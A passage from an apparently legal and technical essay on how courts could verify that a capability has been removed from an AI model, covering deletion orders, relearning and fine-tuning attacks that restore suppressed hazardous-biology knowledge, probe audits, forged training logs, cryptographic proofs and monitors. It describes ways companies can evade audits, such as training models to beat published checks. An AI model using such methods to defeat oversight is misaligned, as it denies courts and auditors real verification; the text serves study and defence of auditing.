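Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, raises a different objection that matters more for orders about capabilities. She argues that the remedy has split into two kinds. Data-based deletion responds to a wrong in making the model, such as collecting data illegally, and rests on the principle that nobody should profit from wrongdoing. Use-based deletion responds to harm from running the model, even if the developer made it lawfully, and resembles a product recall. An order to remove a model's ability to undress people in photographs would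 usually be use-based, while nearly all the precedents are data-based.

Lee treats Rite Aid as the case where the remedy began to expand. The complaint was about how Rite Aid used a face recognition system supplied by another company. But the FTC ordered the deletion of models derived from Rite Aid's pictures, which may not have included the model that misidentified people. Rite Aid could have complied fully while its supplier kept that model and sold it to other shops. The order also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, which protected its customers more directly.

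Deletion can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Several companies may contribute parts to one AI system, and one model may support many unrelated products. If a court orders a language model deleted because one company misused it in a chatbot, a translation service built on the same model could stop working. Lee concludes that courts should match the remedy to the harm, trace the remedy's effects through the supply chain, and have more remedies to choose from.

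*FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, by the privacy campaign group EPIC, defends the order and counts deletion among its "commonsense" measures. EPIC argues that Rite Aid was not much of an outlier, because biometric surveillance systems have a long record of racially unequal harm. If a whole class of systems keeps causing harm, a recall is reasonable, and regulators don't usually wait to find out which component was at fault. A recall works best for a system with one purpose and poorly for a general image model.

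### Copies and descendants

Even a justified deletion order is hard to verify, because weights are files and can easily be copied. Developers save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, throughout training so that they can resume after a crash. They also keep backups, send copies to several data centres and let engineers take versions for experiments. An inspector who watches a company erase one copy can't tell from that whether others remain. If the developer has published the weights, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion, it cannot get them back from everyone who downloaded them.

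A company may be legally required to keep a copy of a model it has been ordered to delete. Everalbum could keep material it would otherwise have had to delete if another legal obligation required it, for instance to preserve evidence in a pending lawsuit. It had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, and within 30 days after the obligation ended, it had to swear that the material had been deleted. The exception is reasonable, but an AI company that faces a series of lawsuits might have to keep such a model for years.

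A capability can also survive in a model that is not a copy. Suppose the illustrator's opponent uses its old model to draw 50,000 pictures in her style, trains a new model on them, and then deletes the old one. The new model could still imitate her style even though it was never trained on her drawings. This can happen unintentionally, because developers routinely use existing models to caption images or generate training examples. Wilf-Townsend warns that a company allowed to keep its models can use them to help train later ones. He points to a face analysis system trained on synthetic images that came partly from models trained on real images.

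The FTC's orders differ in how clearly they cover a model trained on another model's outputs. The Cambridge Analytica order covers any work product that originated even in part from the data, which probably includes such a model. The Everalbum order covers models developed "using" the users' biometric information, and a lawyer could plausibly argue that the second model used only the first model's outputs. A court that wants to reach these models should name them in the order and make the company list every model it trained with the old one's help. The Cambridge Analytica order's demand for a list of recipients is a useful precedent, although the accuracy of a list compiled by the company depends on its honesty and its records.

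Retraining has a similar weakness. Training from scratch is expensive, so a company has a strong incentive to adjust an old checkpoint instead. The finished product may look much the same to a customer, and an outsider would need evidence about the training run to tell which the company had done.

### Missing data and missing capabilities

Even if a company deletes every copy of a model and honestly retrains without the forbidden material, the new model may learn the same capability from other data, as CommonCanvas learned to draw Mickey Mouse from people's own photographs.

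Paravision, which was subject to an FTC deletion order, says it deleted everything the FTC required and that none of the technology it sells learned from the Ever app's users. It trains on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees and images bought from suppliers who must obtain consent. It also reported that its face recognition ranked among the best in the world in vendor tests. This was consistent with the order, since the FTC objected to how the company got its data and not to face recognition. But if the FTC had wanted Paravision to lose the ability to recognise faces, deleting the models would have done very little to achieve that.

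For some capabilities, it is hard to say which data the company should leave out. An image model can learn what bodies look like from medical illustrations and what clothes look like from catalogues, and undressing someone in a photograph may require little more than combining the two. Finding flaws in software requires much of the same knowledge as writing it. Developers have trained models on filtered data to see how much filtering accomplishes, but they could find out only by testing the models, so those experiments belong with the third view.

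Supporters of deletion can answer that some complaints, such as an illustrator's objection to training without her consent, are about the data, and that retraining resolves those. But neither retraining nor deletion is enough for a court that wants the capability gone. A company could delete its image model in March, swear truthfully that no copy survives, and in June release a new one that makes fake nude images of real people just as readily.

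## Third view: removal is shown by failed attempts to restore the capability

An auditor can test whether a capability is gone by trying to restore it. She briefly trains a copy of the altered model on related material and sees how quickly the capability returns. If it returns almost at once, the weights still held most of it. If it returns no faster than in a model that never had it, the company has probably removed it. She doesn't need to know how the company changed the model, so the test also works on a replacement trained from scratch, which may have picked up the same capability from other data.

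Ordinary questions can't show whether a model's capability has been removed or only suppressed. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. Anyone who tested the models with questions would have concluded that the bilingual one had lost its Korean.

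Researchers trained a bilingual model to imitate an English-only model, then trained both on Korean text for 500 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster. A third model, which had started from random weights and learned to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. So the head start came from something left in the old weights. The researchers got the same result with multiplication and division.

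### How a restoration test works

The auditor first fixes a budget, such as a number of training steps, an amount of text or a sum of money. She also decides in advance what result will count as a failure, because otherwise either side could stop the test whenever it liked. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its conditions for a removal claim. It also requires that the model keep its other abilities, and treats a claim as unsupported if a required test is missing.

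Next she divides the target material at random into two parts, retrains the model on one and tests it on the other. Learning the first part must not help anyone work out the second. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the example of the year in which the World Health Organization was founded. Nobody could work out from the dates of other events that it was 1948 rather than 1949. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) similarly requires that the retraining material not directly reveal the answers to the test questions.

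Finally, she gives exactly the same retraining to a control model, a comparable model known never to have learned the target. The best control, if one exists, is the company's own model retrained without the material.

In a hypothetical case, a court orders a company to remove the lyrics of 1,000 songs from a language model, and the company says it has done so. An auditor gives the model the first line of a song and checks whether it can produce the next four lines word for word. She retrains the model on 800 of the songs and tests it on the other 200. She does the same with the model from before the company's changes and with a control model of the same design that was never trained on the lyrics.

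| Retraining steps | Original model | Altered model | Control model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 180 of 200 songs | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 181 | 96 | 5 |
| 200 | 184 | 142 | 8 |

Before retraining, the altered model does exactly as badly as the control, so the company would pass a test based on prompts. After 20 steps, the altered model recites 96 songs and the control recites five. The auditor can't have taught it those songs, because none of the 200 was in the retraining material. After 200 steps, the altered model has closed 76% of the gap between the control and the original, or 134 of 176 songs. The court could reasonably find that the company had suppressed the lyrics but left most of them in the weights.

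A failure to restore the lyrics would have proved less. If the altered model had reached just nine songs, the auditor would know only that this retraining, at this budget, did not bring the lyrics back.

### Early tests found that little had gone

Deeb and Roger used three unlearning methods to remove knowledge from a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The targeted knowledge included the dates of twentieth-century events and answers to questions about hazardous subjects. They focused on altered models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material, then retrained each on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. On knowledge from the model's original training, the altered models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

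That percentage slightly overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. On a question with four options, a model that guesses gets 25%. If the original model scored 80%, guessing alone would produce a "recovery rate" of 31% with nothing recovered. But 88% of 80% is about 70%, which is still four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score, so the conclusion holds.

Deeb and Roger also checked the test itself. They retrained a model on some invented birthdays and tested it on others it had never seen. Its best score was 31.2%, so the retraining had taught it very little about the unseen birthdays. They then built a model that they knew still contained hidden facts, by teaching it birthdays in one half of its layers (the successive stages of its calculation) and unlearning them only in the other half. Its accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought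 it back to 83%.

When the researchers had recently added the facts by fine-tuning, two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. Laboratory benchmarks that use such facts may therefore overstate how well unlearning works on what a model learned in its original training, which is usually what an order will be about.

The following year Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested 65 altered versions of Llama 3, covering eight unlearning methods. The methods were meant to remove background knowledge relevant to biological weapons, measured by a multiple-choice test. The original model scored 70%. The best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, close to guessing. Five kinds of prompt attack raised these scores to 39% at most. When the researchers changed the weights or the model's internal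 signals instead, the scores of seven of the eight models rose to between 57% and 71%. Fine-tuning needed no more than 16 steps and 128 examples.

The eighth model reached only 36%, but it had trouble writing fluently. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a model whose general ability has collapsed is not meaningfully robust. A court should therefore ask for the altered model's scores on ordinary tasks as well as the restoration results. Otherwise, a company could pass by severely damaging the model's general ability.

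Che and colleagues argue that fine-tuning tests are also useful when a company never releases its weights and says that outsiders can't retrain its model. On 64 of the 65 models, fine-tuning recovered at least as much of the capability as the best prompt did. When the UK AI Security Institute attacked the models with prompting methods it had kept secret from the teams defending them, fine-tuning still did as well or better on 60. The researchers compare testing with fine-tuning to designing a building for several times its expected load. If a model withstands retraining, it will probably also withstand prompts that nobody has thought of yet, which testing a product from outside can't cover. This isn't guaranteed, since fine-tuning recovered less than the secret methods did on five models, and all 65 came from the same original.

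### Models that resist restoration

Some models do much better, which matters because a test that no company could pass would be useless to a court. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out documents that contained terms linked to hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. They then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models treated after training, and they did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

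The comparison with Che and colleagues' 16 steps is rough because the models and materials differed, but it suggests that those steps revealed existing knowledge rather than teaching biology from nothing. The filtered models also passed a gentler test, in which fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change their level of hazardous knowledge, while a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal signals on harmful text quickly stopped working.

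The filtered models still answered well when given a biology abstract containing the answer, and no model in the study withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. An order about the weights should state whether the auditor may supply such material.

Filtering requires a company to train again from the start, so a method that achieves the same resistance with less computation would be useful. Lee and colleagues took a model after ordinary unlearning, damaged it by mixing random noise into its weights, and repaired it by training it to imitate the undamaged version. Adding more noise made the capability harder to restore, but the repair took more computation. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. The researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted.

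Those figures come from small models built for the experiment. On a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, the method made hazardous knowledge harder to restore, but it also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 4.88%. Some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they repaired this model too briefly, using text equal to 0.015% of its original training data. A company with its own data and computers might do better, but a test would be needed to show that.

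Results from 2026 are more encouraging for unlearning without a fresh start:

- *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports on a model with 7 billion weights that answered 26% of hazardous-biology questions correctly after unlearning. After three passes through the retraining material, a model treated with a standard method had risen to 51%, while one with the new protection stayed at 26%. With 60 retraining examples the scores were 63% and 36%.
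- *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) includes a never-taught control. Models unlearned a tenth of their dataset and then retrained on a tenth of that. The best version stayed close to the control throughout.
- *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) added a new step to existing methods and found less recovery on three sets of questions, two of them about hazardous knowledge, with little loss of general ability.

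It would now be wrong to tell a court that a few minutes of fine-tuning undoes all unlearning. But 60 examples is very little data compared with O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million tokens, and in each case the inventors were testing their own method, which an opposing expert would try harder to defeat. Deeb and Roger tried many more training settings and got past one method designed to make retraining difficult.

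### Looking inside the model

Retraining is slow, and an auditor may have to repeat it with many settings. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of a hidden capability in the lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to extract one chosen piece of information from those numbers.

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (January 2026), Goel, Ritter and Gurevych used probes to measure how well a model's internal signals revealed whether a text belonged to the material it was supposed to forget, before and after unlearning. They call the information present in both versions residual knowledge, and separate it from any found only in the altered model. Residual knowledge can't exceed one bit, because the question has a yes-or-no answer. In a Llama model, gradient ascent left 0.41 bits,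 RMU, a method that scrambles the signals at a chosen layer, left 0.08, and exact retraining left 0.002.

The measure has some practical value, since models with more residual knowledge were easier to restore by fine-tuning (correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.71 across three model families). But it is a lower bound, so a low figure doesn't clear the company, although a high one is strong evidence against it. It also measures whether a model recognises the material, which is not quite the same as whether the model can recite it.

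*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 398 publicly available unlearned models. It tested whether the models' internal signals still contained words connected with the material they were meant to forget, on questions where those words did not appear in the models' answers. On a scale where 0 is the level of a model never taught the material and 1 is the level of the original model, the median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above 0. One method, which trains a model to say that it doesn't know, had a median of 1.00, so this audit detected no removal by that method.

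To measure recovery fairly, they gave the never-taught model the same retraining. Their audit predicted which models would recover fastest, but not which facts would come back. They also trained models to get a low audit score. The scores fell, but more of the knowledge came back when they retrained the models. This is a serious problem for any regulator that publishes its audit and lets companies train against it. At the very least, the deciding test should be one the company has not trained against.

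The internal audits also disagree with one another. Goel and colleagues found that RMU left less behind, by their measure, than any other approximate method they tried. In the audit by Song and colleagues, RMU's median was 0.88, near the level of the original models. Both audits used the same collection of facts about fictitious authors, although their models and measures differed. A company could choose whichever audit gave the better result. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, that providers may present results selectively in this way.

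Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how well such tests work. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, and built versions whose contents he knew. One version never learned the cities of 48 of the people. In others he suppressed those cities by changing only the later layers, so the earlier layers still held the facts. He then scored each test on how well it told the suppressed versions from the never-taught one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Ordinary questions scored 0.51 to 0.58, retraining 0.65 to 0.80, and probes 0.81 to 0.91.

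Probes did worse on real unlearning methods. In the larger model, they could barely distinguish the RMU version from one that had never learned the facts, scoring at most 0.54. Retraining distinguished them with a score of 0.82. Kaleem worked with models far smaller than commercial ones, so the exact numbers may not hold for commercial models. But if an order defines removal by how hard the capability is to recover, a court should prefer retraining evidence when it conflicts with probe evidence, because retraining measures that difficulty directly.

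### Does the test teach what it claims to find?

A company whose model fails a restoration test can argue that the auditor taught the model the capability. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that fine-tuning and some prompts add new information to a model, so its later answers may reflect the test more than the information it already held. It recommends that testers add as little information as possible. A capable model can need very little teaching. The image model trained on photographs, for example, learned painters' styles from a few dozen works.

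Scores can rise even when a model is trained on false information. O'Brien and colleagues trained some of their filtered models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make them more resistant, but the models' scores on hazardous biology often went up. The researchers suspect that the false documents tuned the models to the subject enough for them to exploit clues in the questions. Answer length was one such clue, since always picking the longest answer on the original test would score 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

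The main way to answer this defence is to compare the altered model with a control model. The control gets the same retraining and the same clues, so whatever the auditor teaches should show up in both. Only the amount by which the altered model outperforms the control counts as evidence of suppression.

Comparison with a control helps even with skills, where learning one part helps with the rest. Deeb and Roger say that their method doesn't suit an ability such as coding, because it can't be divided into independent halves. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments with Korean and arithmetic by comparing how quickly models learned. The control also improved, so the evidence was how much sooner the other model reached the same level.

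A suitable control can be hard to find. Exactly retraining a large commercial model would provide one, but unlearning was supposed to avoid that expense. For lyrics, an auditor might use songs released after the model's training ended. She would retrain the altered model on some of these songs and test it on the others, to see how much such retraining helps with songs the model has never seen. Kaleem made a similar comparison using people the model had never been taught about. The company's defence is strongest when the capability is finding flaws in software, because a suitable control may not exist. Any model that writes good code has probably learned a good deal about how code goes wrong.

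An auditor can also err in the company's favour by choosing the wrong retraining material. Earlier work had concluded that text on the same topic is most effective at reviving forgotten knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that sentences with the same form but about different people or things can revive it too. An auditor who retrained only on related topics might miss a capability that similarly worded questions would have restored. She should try several materials and report all the results, including failed attempts to restore the capability.

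### Removal as a cost of recovery

No amount of testing can fully prove that a capability is gone. A capability that doesn't return after 10,000 training steps may return after 20,000, or with a better method next year. Deeb and Roger concede that their test can't guarantee removal. For instance, if a company hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others.

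Deeb and Roger's strict definition shows what a guarantee would require. Suppose unlearning has truly removed from a model the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. If the organization had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning would be the same, apart from the randomness of training. In mathematical terms, the weights and the year would share zero information. An auditor with one finished model can't rerun history to check this. Deeb and Roger say the definition demands more than safety strictly requires, since it may be enough to make the information sufficiently hard to access.

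Defining removal by the resources needed to restore the capability avoids the problem. An order might require that nobody with the weights, $50,000 of computing and a month of an expert's time can raise the model's score on held-out questions to more than five points above the control's. A company can design a model to meet that requirement, and an auditor can test whether it does. These figures are only illustrations, and the orders against xAI, Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum contain no such requirement.

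Technical measures of effort, such as the number of training steps, can mislead a court about cost. O'Brien and colleagues retrained a model for 10,000 steps, more than in any comparable study they found, but this took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Renting the chips at an assumed $4 an hour each would cost $136. Collecting the text and getting the expertise to use it would cost more, as would retraining a larger model. Even so, a court that wanted to stop a determined criminal group would need evidence from a much larger test.

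The budget for trying to restore the capability could be capped at the cost of teaching it to the control, a model that never had it. If restoring it costs that much, the old weights give nobody a head start, and a stricter order would require a model that can't learn. Below that limit, the budget should depend on who might try to restore the capability. Few people would spend $1,000 to make a chatbot recite a song they could look up, but some would spend far more to find flaws in banking software. Because computing tends to get cheaper, the order should state the budget in computation and data as well as money.

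This standard accepts a model that still holds some trace of the capability if using that trace would take too many resources. It seems about right for an order about what people can do with a model, but it would not satisfy an illustrator who objects to any use of her drawings in training.

### Getting at the weights

Goel and colleagues argue that a trustworthy audit requires inside access to the model. They compare auditing a model to software security, where reading the source code gives much stronger assurance than attacking a program from outside. However, companies guard their weights closely, since a competitor with a leaked copy could run the model for the price of the computers.

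The auditor could run the test without taking a copy of the weights, either on the company's own machines or by submitting retraining material through a fine-tuning service that returns only the retrained model's answers. Both arrangements protect the company's property, but she would have to trust that the model she was given is the one customers use, and someone would still have to decide who gets access.

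A less demanding test uses only the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. There is no reason to expect a model that never learned where someone was born to rank the true city below the others, but Kaleem found that every unlearned model he tried gave the correct city a far lower probability than the model that had never been taught it. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found the same pattern in unlearned models that had matched a retrained model on the phrasings used in their training. On reworded questions, those models made the correct answer about 17 times less likely, on average, than if they had never learned it.

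An outsider could use this test to show that a company had suppressed an answer without fully undoing the learning, but the test couldn't show that the learning had been undone. Lee and colleagues' formerly bilingual model matched the English-only model's probabilities almost perfectly and still had a head start in relearning Korean.

If a company refuses all access, a court can hold the missing test against the party making the claim, as the Amsterdam judge did with xAI's missing evidence.

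## Fourth view: prove how the model was changed, with records and cryptography

An auditor who runs a restoration test needs access to the weights, and if the capability doesn't come back, she learns only that her attempts failed. A company could instead agree with the court on a procedure for removing the material, carry it out, and produce a mathematical proof that it followed every step. Such a proof can keep the weights and training data secret, so the company has less reason to refuse.

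Supporters of this view argue that other evidence is ambiguous. Two models can give nearly identical answers even though only one still has the capability, as happened with the bilingual model that seemed to have lost its Korean. Inspecting the weights doesn't settle whether the company used particular data either.

### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, compare training to building a Lego castle with blocks borrowed from friends. If one friend asks for her block back and another has lent an identical block that is still unused, the builder can hand that one over and leave the castle alone, and nobody can tell from the castle whose block is in it.

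Training offers many such substitutes, because each step usually computes an adjustment for every example in a batch and applies the average. Two batches with no example in common can have almost the same average, especially if they are large. If a batch has b examples and the individual adjustments have variance σ², the chance that the batch's average differs from the overall mean by ε or more is at most σ²/(bε²), so doubling the batch halves the bound. Thudi and colleagues prove that as the batches grow, two datasets drawn from the same source become almost certain to be interchangeable, to within any tolerance above zero.

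The weights can still be evidence against a company. A model that recites a whole chapter almost certainly learned it from some copy of the book. But the weights can't prove the company's innocence, because training with or without the disputed data might have produced the same weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure, and that an auditor can check only whether the company used a particular algorithm.

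*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that definitions based on retraining are generally not auditable, but proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs instead. This test would be easier to run but would have the same weakness as other tests of outputs.

### Training logs and forged entries

The simplest record of a procedure is a log of the training run, containing the weights saved along the way, the examples used at each step and the settings. An auditor can repeat a step and check that she gets the same weights.

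But a company accused of using the illustrator's drawings can alter its genuine log. Without changing the model, it can replace her drawings in the log with other examples that would have produced nearly the same adjustments, then claim that it never used hers. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small model that recognizes handwritten digits. The weights recomputed from the forged entries came within 0.0001 of the logged ones, and within about 0.000001 when the batches were large enough.

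An auditor has to tolerate some discrepancy, because computers round numbers and different chips add them in different orders. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured this discrepancy in models with up to 5.7 million weights. When a forger replaced a whole batch, the discrepancy was usually at least 10,000 times the largest in honest repeats, though only about 100 times in the coarsest number format they tried. Forgeries that replaced a single example were sometimes much closer to the honest range.

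So an auditor can catch most known forgeries, at least in small models, if she knows how much error to expect. This is hard to know because the error depends on the hardware. In one example, an auditor expects errors of about 0.00000001 on her own chip, and wrongly rejects an honest log from a different chip because its errors are up to 100 times as large. With the original hardware and software and the right settings, the error fell to zero. A court that wants to rely on a log should therefore order the company to preserve the machines as well, or at least to record exactly what they were.

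Repeating every step would take as much computation as the original training, so the auditor would probably check a sample. Suppose a run had 100,000 steps and the company forged the 20 that used the illustrator's drawings. If the auditor repeated 300 steps chosen at random, she would have about a 6% chance of picking at least one forged step.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can remove the need for sampling. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework in which the company proves every change to a model from its first training onwards. The framework relies on two tools.

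A company can commit to a file by running it through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and publishing the string. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two files that give the same string, so the company can't later pass off a different file as the original. A well-designed commitment also reveals nothing about the file's contents.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company rewrites a calculation, such as a training run, as a long list of equations that hold only if every step is correct. It then proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all the equations, without disclosing the numbers. Many systems turn the equations into polynomials and test them at random points, as Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *zkLoRA*. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very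 few points, so a false claim almost certainly fails the test.

Suppose the illustrator had contributed her drawings to a company that used this framework, and now wants them out. The process would go like this:

1. Before any training, the company and its users agree on three calculations: how to set the starting weights, how to train and how to unlearn.
2. The company commits to the model, to the information it needs for later training, and to two lists. One list contains the examples in use and the other contains those it has removed. Both start empty, and the company proves that it set the starting weights as agreed.
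3. Whenever it adds data, it publishes new commitments. It proves that the new model came from the previous one by the agreed training, and that no removed example has returned.
4. When the illustrator asks for removal, the company runs the agreed unlearning calculation and moves her drawings to the second list. It proves that it did both, and that nothing has left the second list.
5. For each drawing, it gives her a separate proof that the drawing is on the second list. The two lists have no entry in common, so the drawing is not on the first.

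The illustrator, or an auditor acting for her, checks each proof against the commitments from before and after the change. She also recomputes the string for her own drawing. Someone has to keep checking later updates, because the company could otherwise put the drawings back.

Eisenhofer and colleagues define their guarantee as a game that a dishonest company tries to win, as cryptographers often do. The company wins if all its proofs pass even though an example it removed in one round is back in the training data in a later round. They prove that a company with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of winning, provided the hash function and the proof system are secure.

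The proofs would show whether the company started training again or only adjusted an old checkpoint, because they would trace the model back to the agreed starting weights. An ordinary inspection of a retrained model can't establish this.

But the guarantee covers only exact records. Even a slightly cropped drawing gets a different string. The framework also labels each record with the user who supplied it, so the same drawing from a second user counts as a separate record. Copies of the illustrator's work posted by her fans could therefore stay in the training data without making any proof false. To cover those copies, an order would have to list them or make a search for near-duplicates part of the agreed procedure.

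### Choosing what remains

A company can also follow the rules and still defeat their purpose. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, studied providers that retrain without the removed data but choose which remaining examples to use at each step, so that the model learns much the same thing as it did from the removed data. The log is accurate, so it passes even if the auditor tolerates no error. The same approach can defeat a check in which data owners plant marked examples and later look for their effects.

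Such a company used the forbidden data to decide what to train on. An order to stop using that data ought to forbid this, even though the company trained only on data it was allowed to use.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, point out that proving a calculation doesn't by itself prevent this. They would select examples using randomness that outsiders can verify, so that the company can't choose them. Random selection doesn't help if the dataset contains near-duplicates of the removed material, so they also require a proof that flags remaining examples with very similar effects on training. A court would then have to decide what to do about the flagged examples, some of which may belong to people who are happy for the company to use them.

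### The cost for large models

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested their system on very small models. They trained the linear model in the table below on 100 examples, each described by ten numbers, and then had it unlearn ten of those examples.

| Calculation | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the linear model | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Unlearning by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
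| Unlearning by training in reverse | 53 s | 20 s |
| Training a network with four hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

Other systems handle larger models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. One, called Kaizen, takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image model with about 10 million weights. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take 2.8 years. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights, and Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove the full training of such models with current techniques.

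Some methods prove less than the full training process. Liao and colleagues prove only a light form of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They applied their method to models with up to 13 billion weights. It could cover a company that removes a capability by fine-tuning, but not one that retrains from scratch. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a language model to authorised datasets without proving every training step. For a removal order, the company would still need to show that it used no other data in training.

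Liang and colleagues prove how the finished model performs and leave out its training. The company commits to its weights before the auditor chooses her test passages, then proves the score that the committed model gets on them. The researchers estimate that proving the score on one passage of 512 tokens would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. The estimates are sums of timings for separate parts of the calculation, so a complete system might be slower.

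This would help with a problem that came up in the Amsterdam case, where Offlimits could not disclose its prompts without letting xAI block them. Once a company has committed to its weights, it can't adapt them to the prompts. For the hypothetical order about song lyrics, an auditor could test 200 songs on a model with 13 billion weights in a little over seven hours, without seeing the weights. She could also set an upper and a lower limit for the score, to catch a model that assigns the lyrics a suspiciously low probability as well as one that still retains them.

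But this also tests only outputs, so a model that still has the capability would pass if its answers were close enough to those of a model without it. A company could run a restoration test while keeping the weights secret if it could also prove that it had fine-tuned the committed model on material chosen by the auditor, and then prove the new score. The components for that seem to exist, at least for light fine-tuning.

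Another option is trusted hardware, in which a protected part of a chip runs the calculation and signs the result. This takes less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but the court has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such chips.

### A valid proof of an ineffective procedure

Of the unlearning methods in the table above, gradient ascent, which trains the model in reverse, took the least computation to prove. But Goel and colleagues found that it left far more residual knowledge than exact retraining. A company could prove beyond reasonable dispute that it had run gradient ascent exactly as agreed, and an auditor might then restore the capability in a few minutes. The framework lets the parties choose the unlearning method, so the court would still need evidence from restoration tests that the chosen method works.

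Exact retraining is a better procedure to prove, but even if the proof is flawless, the new model could still have learned the capability from other data, as CommonCanvas did with Mickey Mouse.

A company can also fake evidence of unlearning without removing anything. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) measure how much less likely an answer is under the altered model than under the original. They count a large gap for the removed data and a small gap for everything else as evidence of deletion. When an unlearning method doesn't produce a clear gap, they train the model to widen it. They then let the original model draft the answers and discard any draft that the gap marks as removed material. With all eleven unlearning methods they tried, the evidence became as strong as for a model retrained without the data.

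Tiwary and colleagues present this as an improvement for users, and it may be one for somebody who only wants the answers to stop. But it is suppression, because the original weights remain and still generate the answers. A court that accepted the gap as proof of removal would be relying on a number that the company computes and has trained its model to produce.

Even a sound proof covers only the model named in the commitments. It doesn't rule out a second copy or a model trained on the first one's outputs. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat securely erasing data and checking that customers get the updated model as separate problems.

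Most companies will also have started too late to use these methods. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, note that such methods depend on things like retained records, compatible algorithms or supporting infrastructure. A company that trained its model years ago without cryptographic commitments can commit now to a list of what it says was the training data, and prove that it unlearned part of that list, but the proof would not show whether the list was complete.

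### What a court could do with it

A proof would still be much better than the sworn statements the FTC has relied on. An executive who swears that the company has retrained its model may be lying or may have been misled by the engineers. With a proof, the court would know which model the claim concerns, which records the company left out and which calculation it ran, and an opposing expert could check all this without seeing any trade secrets. The judge would need that expert to explain exactly what had been proved. Otherwise, the judge could easily assume that proof of a narrow claim settles the whole case.

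Commitments are useful even without zero-knowledge proofs. In the system designed by Liang and colleagues, committing to a model takes roughly two minutes per billion weights. A judge could order a company to commit to its weights, training logs and list of training data as soon as a lawsuit begins. If the company later gave an expert a different model or an edited log, the expert would find that it didn't match the commitment. The company could still commit to a forged log, but it would have to forge it before knowing what the expert would ask.

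For a large model, a court might therefore ask for early commitments, a proof of the fine-tuning used to unlearn the material, and a restoration test on the committed weights. An executive would still have to swear that the company had kept no other copy.

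## Fifth view: appoint a monitor with inside access

An executive's oath that no other copy exists is more credible if someone independent can verify it. A monitor with inside access can search the company's storage, ask engineers what they kept, and check that the phone app runs the same weights that passed the test. She can repeat these checks after the next update.

Supporters of this view think no single test can establish compliance. Product testers can miss anything they don't try, and an attempt to restore the capability might fail in March but succeed in June. A monitor can use every kind of evidence and adjust the mix as the product changes. She can also deal with honest mistakes quickly. If an update accidentally brings back the illustrator's style, she can tell the engineers that afternoon, so the two sides needn't spend months arguing about contempt.

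### Why courts avoided constant supervision

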